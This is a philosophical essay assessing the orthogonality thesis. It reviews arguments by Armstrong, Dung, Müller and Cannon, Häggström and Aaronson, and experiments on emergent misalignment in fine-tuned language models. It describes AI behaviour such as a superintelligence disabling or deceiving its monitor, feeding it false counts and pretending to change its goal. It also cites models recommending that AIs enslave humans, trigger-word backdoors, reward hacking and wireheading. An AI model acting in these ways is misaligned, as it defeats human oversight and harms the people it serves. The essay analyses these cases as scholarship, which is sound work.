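Armstrong imagines a gunman giving you orders. You would put all your ingenuity into following them, and the gun wouldn't make you any more or less intelligent. He then combines the two roles in one program. One part is a human-level planner that values its own survival above everything. The other part, the gunman, needs only enough intelligence to measure progress towards some goal *G* and to erase the planner if progress stops. The program as a whole pursues *G*. Armstrong adds that if the planner were anything like a human, it would soon adopt *G*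 as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, and the designers could then remove the gunman.

This can't simply be scaled up, because a simple monitor would have to control a planner far cleverer than itself. A superintelligence that wanted to survive would try to disable the gunman or feed it a false count of paperclips. Armstrong offers a stronger version, in which a large committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to *G*, checks everything the superintelligence does. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick or seduce any such committee. So the argument extends the thesis to agents somewhat more intelligent than humans, but not to arbitrarily intelligent ones.

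Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which aliens pay us for paperclips, supports a more general argument. Working out how many paperclips a factory will produce is the same problem whether you want the money or the paperclips.

This argument assumes that we could change a superintelligence's motive without impairing its planning. I think it is the best of the arguments that don't depend on existing machines, because it starts from something most critics accept. Someone who believes that every superintelligence would be kind believes that a kind one is possible. If aliens offered to pay for paperclips, and the payment could cure enough diseases, a kind superintelligence would make paperclips superbly. The critic therefore already accepts that physics allows superintelligent planning for paperclips, and has to argue that the difficulty lies in changing the motive.

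Motive and performance might be connected. In a mind that has grown through learning, a motive may be spread through everything the mind does, so that nobody could remove it without affecting the rest. In human beings, the one kind of mind we know well, the two aren't entirely separate, since people often work differently for money than for love.

Armstrong describes a way to avoid the operation. Suppose a kind superintelligence would make paperclips for a day in return for something it valued. We promise the reward, let it work, and switch it off that evening without giving the reward. The next day we do the same with a fresh copy. Each copy's work depends only on its program and what we tell it, so switching it off afterwards can't change what it has done.

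However, each copy has to believe the promise, and a superintelligence might realize that we are lying. Even if it never did, no copy would want paperclips for their own sake. The arrangement would pass Armstrong's test for having a goal, since it would keep producing paperclips, but it wouldn't be the agent Bostrom describes.

### The oracle

Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. He connects it to a human-level AI with goal *G*, which asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and chooses the one that best serves *G*. Together they form a superintelligence with goal *G*. He concludes that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must say that oracles are impossible.

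The argument is attractive because accurate predictions are useful to anybody. The same weather forecast helps one person plan a picnic and another plan an air raid.

One weakness is that the human-level AI has to think of the options. A beginner at chess could play like a champion by asking about every legal move, since there are usually only a few dozen. But nobody can list every possible way to build a paperclip industry, and if the AI asks only about mediocre plans, accurate forecasts can only help it choose the best of those.

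The AI can get around this by asking for its plan in binary, one digit at a time: "Of all the plans that start this way, does the one that leads to the most paperclips have a 0 next, or a 1?" A plan of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 8,000 questions. The oracle would then do all the planning, but each question has a factual answer, so an oracle that could answer any factual question could answer these.

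To reach superintelligence, the argument therefore has to assume that such an oracle is physically possible and would answer anyone. Critics who expect every superintelligence to be kind can reject this assumption. An oracle has to decide which evidence to look for and which questions to think about, so it may need goals of its own. If those goals were kind, it would lie to a paperclip maximizer or refuse to help it.

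Armstrong replies that every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own possible actions, and that it would be strange if this general skill worked only for certain goals. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a superintelligence would lose the skill if its goal changed, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that all physically possible superintelligences would have the skill but never use it to help others.

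### Learning from almost any reward

Dung's argument relies most on existing machines. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward. The designers choose the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each result gets, and the same learning method works with very different reward functions. Dung argues that this is a small-scale version of the orthogonality thesis, because a system can become excellent at maximizing more or less any reward function.

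Some of the evidence comes from designers' mistakes. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The program became very good at something nobody had reason to want, steering in circles to hit the same targets again and again without ever finishing the race.

Dung mentions several limits, including that the reward can't be too rare. A program rewarded only for completing a paperclip factory would try things at random, never complete one, and so never learn. This limits what we can teach directly, though a system might still acquire the same goal in another way.

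He also leaves open the most important premise, that a wide variety of reward functions could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Perhaps only a few could, since a system that learned everything it knew from counting paperclips in a simulated factory would know a lot about wire but little about law or people. If so, broad ability would limit which reward functions a system could have been trained on, and so indirectly which goals it could have.

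Designers can avoid part of this problem by teaching the abilities first. AI companies train a language model to predict large amounts of text before they use reinforcement learning, so the model has much of its knowledge before it receives any reward. Dung notes that his reasoning may not extend to systems trained without rewards, since the philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that purely supervised systems, which only learn to reproduce examples, can't have goals. If Butlin is right, a model could acquire much of its knowledge before it had any goal, which is roughly what a defender of orthogonality would hope for.

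A system can also learn a goal different from the one it was rewarded for. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Its reward had depended on the coin, but it had learned to go right. So a reward function doesn't determine what a system will pursue in new situations. This makes it harder to install a particular goal, but it doesn't show that the range of possible goals is narrow.

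### What happened when researchers changed a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, directly tests whether a system's dispositions can change while its abilities stay the same. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws with no warning about them, an experiment they first reported in February 2025. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

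Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to someone tired of her husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call this emergent misalignment.

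A control model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to show. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a certain word appeared in the user's message, so the same network, with the same knowledge, could behave well or badly.

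In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, and only two became consistently more misaligned after training on the insecure code. They also note that the original eight questions were ones that had produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

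Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training, and found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 steps, and significant misalignment appeared only later in training. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would help, because a model they studied kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun. The disagreement may depend mainly on how much of the skill one insists on keeping.

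Two saved copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly the same ability to write insecure code, but one was much more hostile than the other. This is good evidence for the orthogonality thesis, though on a very small scale.

### Whether the change cost competence

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, has suggested that a mind's sensitivity to moral considerations and its general ability to learn may be so closely connected that removing one would seriously damage the other. If so, models that become misaligned should also become worse at other things.

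Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. They also tested each model's scientific knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions, and checked whether its answers made sense. The table gives the averages. A misalignment score of 0 means no change, and 1 is the worst possible score.

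| Model | Misalignment | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

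Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability. Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case, because it had the second-largest shift towards misalignment but lost very little ability. Ministral-3-14B shifted most and also lost the most ability, so part of its high misalignment score may come from worse answers rather than worse intentions.

The last column is less favourable to the orthogonality thesis. Every model gave fewer coherent answers, and six lost more than 10 points. Domingues and colleagues think this is a side effect of fine-tuning, since the models that lost the most coherence weren't always those that became most misaligned. That seems plausible, because training hard on a narrow set of examples can degrade any model's answers. But they scored behaviour only on coherent answers, so for some models the misalignment figures describe a smaller and possibly unrepresentative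 set of answers.

These results count against a tight link between good dispositions and competence, at least in these models and on these tests. They are weaker evidence against Railton's suggestion, because arithmetic problems don't test the skills that moral sensitivity would be most likely to support, such as understanding what other people need. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. They suspect that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because their fine-tuning method didn't reach most of its unusual architecture.

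### Whether these dispositions are final goals

An agent with a final goal should steadily pursue something, and the insecure-code models don't. Betley and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model that recommends enslaving humanity in one answer and gives sensible advice in the next four isn't pursuing anything, so it fails even Armstrong's undemanding test for having a goal.

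Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge more caution about research of this kind. They point out that alarming behaviour can come from a genuine internal goal, but a model may also be playing a role, following an ambiguous instruction, or applying a habit such as "finish the task". The measurements are also fragile. When they had AI judges rescore the same answers under different settings, the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless examples of unpopular artistic tastes, 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned.

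There is better evidence that models represent goals of some sort. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines coding tasks with several sub-goals, such as implementing merge sort, a method of putting a list in order. It reports that parts of the network encode the next sub-goal before the model writes the code for it. The same encoding could trigger that sub-goal in a different programming language, so it seems to represent what the code is for and not just the next few words.

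But these are instrumental goals, and the user supplied the overall task. They show that a trained network can represent an aim and act on it, which is part of what a paperclip maximizer would need. It is much harder to tell whether any current model pursues something for its own sake, and the answer partly depends on how "goal" is defined. Dung treats talk of goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and by that standard a game-playing program already has them. On a more demanding definition, the evidence from trained systems concerns dispositions that might one day belong to an agent with final goals.

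### Whether an agent would keep its goal

The arguments so far concern an agent at one moment, but a paperclip maximizer that could rewrite itself might not want paperclips for long. The usual reply is that it would judge any new goal by its current one, and so refuse to change its goal.

Dung considers the objection that human beings often reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But if only basic drives are final goals, then nearly all human beings have the same few, and Armstrong's saints and accountants no longer illustrate a wide range of final goals. A defender of orthogonality therefore can't easily use both Dung's reply and Armstrong's examples.

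Dung's other reply is better. Reinforcement learning sets a system's goals by a process that doesn't involve its own reasoning, so reasoning need not change them. Human goals may arise differently. But this reply works only if the gap between reward and goal is small.

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still fail to, as emergent misalignment shows. If it tried to improve its programming skills by training on carelessly chosen examples, it might change much more than those skills, including its goal. It might not notice, because it would judge the change by its new goal. A careful agent could save copies along the way and test each one, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. But it would need a reliable test for whether a copy still wanted paperclips, and researchers don't yet have a reliable test for any goal.

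The claim that agents keep their goals also risks becoming true by definition. Miller and colleagues discuss wireheading, in which an agent discovers that it can tamper with the internal counter that measures its success. If a supposed paperclip maximizer did this and stopped making paperclips, they would say we had been wrong about its goal and it had wanted a high number on the counter all along. This may be the right description, but if we redescribe in this way every agent that abandons its goal, no observation could count against goal preservation.

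### Armstrong's case against convergence

Armstrong thinks the idea that superintelligences would converge on a few goals sounds plausible only because of its wording. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, but "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds absurd. He quotes someone online who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But a chess computer has no information about hungry people, so it is a poor test of what a machine that understands the world would do.

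In his main argument, he supposes that someone with goal *G* can build a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence with goal *G* is possible. If convergence is true, every attempt to build one with *G* must still fail, even when the designer knows about the danger and tries everything available to prevent it. An AI that tries to keep *G* while improving itself must also fail to keep it. This would have to be true of the vast majority of goals.

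The argument is persuasive against someone who accepts that such superintelligences could exist but thinks they would all drift towards the same goals. It is less persuasive against someone who denies that they could exist, because that person expects every attempt to create one to fail. Armstrong relies on his unlimited designer to show that they could exist, but this doesn't settle whether they could.

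He also asks why failed attempts should converge, since a designer who misses the target might end up with any of a huge range of goals. The fine-tuning experiments partly support him. Training a model on insecure code led it to praise Nazis, which nobody had intended. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models which began with the best behaviour deteriorated most, and that larger models were more susceptible. If greater ability pulled models towards morality, we might expect larger models to be less susceptible. But size is a crude measure of ability, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility among their models.

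On the other hand, the accidents resemble one another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers found that this kind of training strengthens a "toxic persona" feature inside models. One explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more like a kind of villain it had already learned from human writing. That would be some evidence for incompleteness, the weaker claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach, at least for easy methods like these. A model that drew its dispositions from human writing would learn cruelty easily, but would much more rarely acquire an exclusive love of paperclips.

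### Rivals

The paperclip maximizer that Miller and colleagues imagine changes its own goals to win the trust of others. Whether an agent would have reason to do this depends on its surroundings, which they divide into three classes:

- **No serious rivals.** The agent is so powerful that it needn't care how others treat it. It has no reason to change its goal.
- **A few powerful rivals.** The agent has to gain some trust, so it will probably make some changes, and which ones it makes will depend partly on how well it understands its situation.
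- **Extreme competition.** Many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources and don't agree to limit the competition. Any agent slightly less effective than its neighbours dies.

In the last class, the agents give up nearly everything they once cared about. Let *p* be the share of an agent's goals devoted to influencing others, for example by being trustworthy or frightening, with the rest left for things like paperclips. Suppose a higher *p* brings in more resources. If every agent has *p* = 0.5, one that moves to 0.51 gains an advantage, and those that stay at 0.5 die. The same thing then happens at 0.51, and so on until *p* is close to 1.

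Miller and colleagues think the survivors might all end up with almost the same goals, but they allow for exceptions. If aggressive agents do well among passive ones but ruin each other, a stable population will contain both kinds. If the agents could agree on a maximum for *p* and catch cheaters, they could keep much of what they originally valued.

Changing goals even once can be dangerous for an agent, because it will judge the next change by its new goal. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of half paperclips and half thumbtacks. A third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Say war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, which scores 10 by their shared goal. Giving in would produce no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, which scores 50. So both give in, and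 the former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its goal, it should also give itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original standard. With this safeguard, the former paperclip maximizer would go to war, since 10 paperclips are better than none. But the safeguard makes the agent less trustworthy to its allies, and it changed its goal so that they would trust it.

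These cases count against the strong thesis, but the weak thesis needs only one suitable environment, and a region of space with no rivals is compatible with physics. If a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is physically possible, competition is no reason to think it couldn't last there.

The strong thesis may matter more in practice, because a paperclip maximizer built on Earth would start out among people who could switch it off. But changing its goal would help the machine only if others could see the change, and Miller and colleagues add that falsely convincing people it had changed would help it even more. Researchers can now identify some of a model's sub-goals while it writes code, but nobody can reliably identify its final goal, if it has one. Until somebody can, a paperclip maximizer among humans would have more reason to pretend to change its goal than to change it.

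## How to check which reading an objection reaches

Someone might object that no company will ever build a paperclip maximizer because nobody would pay for one. This is probably true, but it doesn't count against any of the three readings of the orthogonality thesis, since none of them implies that anyone will build one. Published objections are better than this, but several also use evidence about one claim to try to refute another. Defenders of the thesis make similar mistakes when arguing for it.

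Checking an objection takes three steps:

1. Name the reading it attacks, going by its wording and by the version of the thesis it quotes.
2. Ask whether the evidence is of the right kind for that reading.
3. Use the nesting rules to see which other readings fall with it.

To show that a pairing of intelligence and goal is incoherent, a critic has to derive a contradiction from what the words mean. To show that it is metaphysically impossible, the critic needs a fact about the nature of intelligence or of goals, comparable to the fact that water is H2O. To show that it is physically impossible, the critic has to find an obstacle in the laws of nature that no design could get around. Observations about which minds evolution has produced, or which ones companies are likely to build, bear on how likely a pairing is, but all three readings are about whether it is possible.

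By the nesting rules, a contradiction would refute all three readings. A fact about the natures of things would refute only the metaphysical and physical readings, and a physical obstacle would refute only the physical one. If our laws hold in every possible world, though, a physical obstacle would refute the metaphysical reading too. Evidence about the likelihood of a given combination of intelligence and goals would refute none of the readings, although it may be the most useful evidence for someone deciding how much to worry.

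### Two ways to slip

Defenders of the thesis make a mistake when they show that an agent's description contains no contradiction and then argue as if they had shown that physics allows the agent, or that we should expect it. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* compares this to a motte and bailey, a castle whose owners lived in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. The motte is the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and motives is possible in theory. One bailey is the claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. Another, harder to defend, is that intelligence and motives are unrelated, so a superintelligence is almost certain to be hostile, because very few of the goals it might have leave room for people.

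The essay gives examples of the bailey, the stronger reading of the thesis that is harder to defend. The philosopher William MacAskill writes that in the scenario he associates with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the machine's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. Another paper cites Bostrom for the claim that a superintelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary". In a small poll, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version of the poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the original wording may have caused some of the confusion.

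Possible goals needn't be equally likely. A loaded die can land on any face, but it lands on some more often than others. Most developers want an AI that gets on with people. The essay gives this as one reason the goals we end up with may be far from a random draw. The developers could fail, but how often they would fail is an engineering question, and the coherence of paperclip maximizers doesn't help answer it.

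The essay makes a similar mistake. It presents as safe the claim that almost no pairing is "logically inconsistent or ruled out by physics", but only the part about logical inconsistency is safe. Later it correctly distinguishes the claim that we know of no law linking intelligence to motives from the claim that no such law exists. It points out that the law relating mass to gravity would have seemed wildly improbable to anyone who guessed it long before its discovery.

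Critics who show that a pairing of intelligence and goal is unlikely or hard to produce are wrong to conclude from this that it is impossible. Plutonium, for example, hardly occurs in nature, and producing the first few kilograms took an enormous industrial effort, but the laws of physics always allowed it.

### Would a wider intelligence question its goal?

Müller and Cannon accuse defenders of a different equivocation. They set out the case for existential risk from AI (the risk that it will wipe out humanity) as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid.

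On their account, the premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree. It includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality premise concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that somebody has already set. They then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" throughout.

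If both premises use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. A chess program plays superbly but threatens nobody, because it represents nothing beyond its board. To become a threat, it would have to reason about the wider world and work out, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Once it can do that, Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why its reasoning should stop short of asking whether winning matters. Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. People who worry about AI accept that this machine could think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

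They think orthogonality is no longer plausible if both premises are about general intelligence. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a mind much more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon don't specify a sense of "can", so the check has to start from their evidence that some intelligent agents revise their goals. The thesis requires only that, for each pairing of an intelligence level and a goal, some possible agent has both. The fact that people change their minds about what matters doesn't show that every intelligent agent must. To count against any of the three readings, Müller and Cannon would have to show that general intelligence *necessarily* leads an agent away from goals like making paperclips.

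Their own illustrations don't show this either. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general has a much wider view, but every decision she makes still serves victory. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess. That adult already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. In both cases somebody weighs one thing they care about against another, but a machine that cares only about paperclips has nothing else to weigh against them.

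Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, which considers four ways a superintelligence might fail to act on better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do it, reflect but never revise them, or revise them and then not act. He rules out inability because a superintelligence by definition outdoes us in every domain, including ethics. He rules out revising without acting because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. That leaves a machine that may or may not reflect much, perhaps depending on its design, and that rarely revises its goals because it judges any proposed goal by the one it has.

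Häggström answers the complaint about Go by distinguishing two ways in which a thought can be accessible to a mind. The mind may be able to consider the thought, or it may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can. But intelligence makes some conclusions *harder* to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because it helps a mind avoid falsehoods. He suggests that "killing all humans has negative utility" is a falsehood of this sort for a machine that cares only about Go, since to such a machine "negative utility" means fewer wins.

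This works for "utility", a technical term that people often define relative to an agent, but less well for ordinary moral words. When people call killing wrong, they don't mean that it reduces the number of Go games won, and a machine that understood English would know that. If there are objective moral truths, the machine should agree that killing is wrong, and the question is then whether agreeing would motivate it.

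Dung has a reply that doesn't depend on the machine rejecting any moral claim. He allows that it could perfectly answer questions about what it ought to do, and could probably reconsider its goal, but being able to reconsider it doesn't give the machine a motive to do so. Most adults could memorize a telephone directory given enough time, but almost none want to. A paperclip maximizer would have a motive to rewrite its goal only if that led to more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the maximizer and promises it a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it will adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. After reflecting, the maximizer accepts and rewrites itself to get the paperclips.

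Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument for risk. One is to assume relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, so that a machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They complain that defenders never state or justify this assumption. But defenders don't need it, because the thesis is only about what agents could want. Someone can believe that a universe of paperclips would be an objective disaster and that a machine could want one.

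The other repair is to assume that a superintelligence might have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon reply that the argument would then no longer need orthogonality. They have a point, since one possible bad goal is enough to make AI dangerous, whereas the thesis covers almost all goals. This gives defenders a reason to rely on a weaker claim, but it doesn't count against the thesis.

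Their version of the argument does contain a shift in meaning, but the word that shifts is "can", whether or not "intelligence" does too. "A realistic prospect" describes our world, while Bostrom's "could in principle" most naturally means logical possibility. Whichever notion of intelligence it uses, the argument needs the physical reading, and any estimate of the size of the risk needs likelihoods too. Häggström observes that a risk is a non-zero probability, and that uncertainty about whether moral truths would tame a superintelligence can lower that probability without reducing it to zero. That seems right, but he treats those truths as the only thing that could defeat the argument, and an obstacle unrelated to morality could also defeat it.

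Müller and Cannon say their conclusion could well be wrong, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

### Moral sense and the ability to learn

Railton suggests that moral sensitivity and general learning depend on each other. This looks like a stronger threat because it would explain why an amoral superintelligence couldn't exist, but the claim in the passage Dung quotes is conditional. *If* the two capacities have a common root, then moral responsiveness *could* be a deep feature of highly intelligent machines. Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence has to be moral. Railton seems to conclude that systems that become superintelligent will acquire moral abilities by default.

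So the target is a claim about likelihood, and all three readings can survive even if Railton is right.

Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. This is relevant to his question, but turning his suggestion into a claim about physical impossibility would take much more evidence. Psychopaths are human beings whose brains developed unusually, and what goes wrong in one kind of brain may not go wrong in every kind of mind. Also, even if removing moral sensitivity damages a mind that relies on it, a mind built without it may not need it.

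The phrase "responsive to ethically relevant features" can also mean either noticing those features or caring about them. A con artist notices fear and loneliness as quickly as a good nurse does, and responds by asking for money. If responsiveness means noticing, a paperclip maximizer that had to deal with people would be very responsive, and its goal could stay the same. If it means caring, we need evidence that minds that don't care learn less well in general. In the fine-tuning experiments on language models, several models became much nastier without losing much measured ability, which is evidence against this, though the tests were narrow.

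### Goals too big for the mind

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) argues in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) that Bostrom's own exceptions defeat his thesis, because huge regions of the space of goals are beyond any mind without the capacity for them. Cannon compares Bostrom's 2012 paper with his 2014 book. In the paper, Bostrom calls the constraints on pairing intelligence with goals "weak", while in the book he says only that "some qualifications could be added". In both, he insists that the qualifications mustn't obscure the basic point.

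Cannon (2015), in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, proposes instead that a simple mind can have only simple goals, while a complex mind can have simple or complex ones. On a graph with intelligence along the bottom and the complexity of goals up the side, the possible agents would fill roughly the triangle below the diagonal.

Counting goals makes his case look even stronger. Suppose a mind has room for a goal that takes up to 1,000 bits to write down. There are about 2^1,001 such goals. There are about 1,024 times as many goals of up to 1,010 bits, so the mind can hold fewer than one in a thousand of those. Since descriptions of goals can be arbitrarily long, almost all goals are too long for any given finite mind. If "more or less any final goal" is a claim about the number of goals, it is false for every agent with limited memory.

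This objection applies to all three readings, because a mind with no room for its own goal is a contradiction. But it rules out only part of Cannon's graph. Armstrong had already excluded goals that are too complex for the agent to function, and the remaining goals include the ones people have worried about. A complex mind can easily hold the goal "Make as many paperclips as possible", so the paperclip maximizer sits near the bottom right-hand corner of the graph, well inside the region of possible agents.

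Cannon adds two limits. First, human beings are more intelligent than butterflies but may be unable, because of their anatomy, to have some of the goals that butterflies have. This is a fact about one design, though, and the thesis claims only that some agent with human-level intelligence could have a butterfly's goals. Second, a mind that urgently wants to destroy its environment might not stay intelligent for long, because it needs the environment to keep running. This counts against some combinations of intelligence and goals that have to last. The paperclip maximizer also intends to consume its surroundings eventually, but a good planner would leave its own computers until the end.

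Cannon warns that people carelessly assume a superintelligence's goals will be compatible with theirs, and he thinks the range of goals his hypothesis still allows is wide enough to be dangerous.

### A pretty large angle

Some critics say explicitly that their objection is about likelihood. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson rejects only what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis and offers a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in its place. He thinks the angle between intelligence and good goals is large but less than 90 degrees. The name plays on the statistical meaning of "orthogonal", which is "uncorrelated". If we draw two variables as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at 90 degrees, about 0.17 at 80 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees.

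He grants that there could be a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips, just as there are brilliant, widely read people who now care mostly about heroin. He argues that somebody normally has to make an effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He therefore concedes every reading of the thesis for the paperclip maximizer, and he avoids the critics' usual mistake because he denies that such a machine would be trivial to get, not that it is possible.

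His evidence is the right kind for a claim about likelihood, but it isn't very strong. He regards education as a means of moral improvement, and argues that anyone who accepts the practical version can't. But education might improve people by working on sympathies they already have, in which case it could make most humans better and do nothing for a machine that had none. He also calls the Second World War a test of orthogonality on the scale of a civilization, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted more thoughtful people. However, the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists and one of the cruellest governments of the century.

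Aaronson's best point concerns the kind of AI that companies now build. He says ChatGPT's goal could be to be helpful, to predict the next word, both or neither, depending on how we describe it. Future systems might likewise have partial or changeable goals. He adds that if the pursuit of wisdom were one of them, that would rule out a machine that harvests the iron from our blood. The good behaviour would then come from one of the machine's goals and not from its intelligence alone, which is compatible with the thesis.

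Aaronson has since become less confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of that name, he says he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In a comment below the post, he explains orthogonality for humans as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make you less likely to become a Nazi. That belief is about correlation, so it could be false even if almost every combination of intelligence and goals were possible.

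### Do values tell a mind what to think about?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) has the most ambitious argument of the group, because it claims to find a physical limit. It starts with the frame problem, an intelligent system's difficulty in working out what is relevant to its situation without examining everything. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves in each of roughly 60 turns, so there are about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could go through them all. A chatbot has even more possible answers to a question, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2,000 different strings of 500 words.

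On this account, living things avoid this explosion because evolution has given them values that filter for relevance, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". An animal notices the thorn bush and the water hole and ignores most of the rest. Large language models get a similar filter from human writing. The paper argues that if someone removed these values and forced a system to maximize a single quantity, such as paperclips, the explosion would return and paralyse it.

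A limit on computation is the right kind of evidence for an attack on the physical reading, but the chess example undermines the argument. Chess programs whose only goal is to win beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself, with a reward based only on the final result, so its single goal was enough to teach it what was relevant. The paper's argument uses "value" in two senses. A mind does need to value some lines of thought more than others as means to its end, but this doesn't require any particular final goal, or more than one.

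The paper could reply that chess is a closed world and real life is open-ended. It lists many things that might obstruct a paperclip maximizer, including hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and correctly concludes that no agent could plan for all of them. But an organization trying to eradicate malaria also faces an endless list of obstacles, and it makes progress by dealing with those that seem most likely to matter. The explosion of possible obstacles makes perfect planning impossible whatever the goal.

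The paper comes closest to a selective obstacle when it argues that flexible minds need many competing values, and that obsession with one goal would confine an AI to a narrow niche. If this were a law of nature, it would count against the paperclip maximizer but not against creatures like us. But a single final goal can produce many subordinate concerns, because a machine that wants paperclips has to care about electricity, metal prices, the weather and its rivals. The law also wouldn't link intelligence to goodness, because it would rule out a machine that wanted only to reduce suffering and allow one with competing desires for paperclips, thumbtacks and staples.

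The values that evolution does build in aren't especially kind either. According to the paper, natural selection promotes selfishness, and the only reason we needn't expect AI to seek power is that it hasn't evolved that way. The paper ends with a warning that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, for example by competing with us for electricity. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that high intelligence excludes hostile goals.

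The critics' slip shows in their wording. After calling paperclip scenarios unrealistic, the paper says that the thesis "does not apply" to language models, and its introduction extends this to "real-world intelligence" in general. At most, the evidence shows that current language models usually come with human values. Even that link is looser than the paper suggests. The paper puts the probability that a model would propose feeding human flesh to a paperclip factory at zero, but after a modest amount of training on insecure code, GPT-4o recommended that AIs enslave humanity.

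### What a critic of the physical reading owes

Anyone who says that physics *forbids* a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, and superintelligences with most other strange goals, has to identify a law-like obstacle that blocks those goals but not others.

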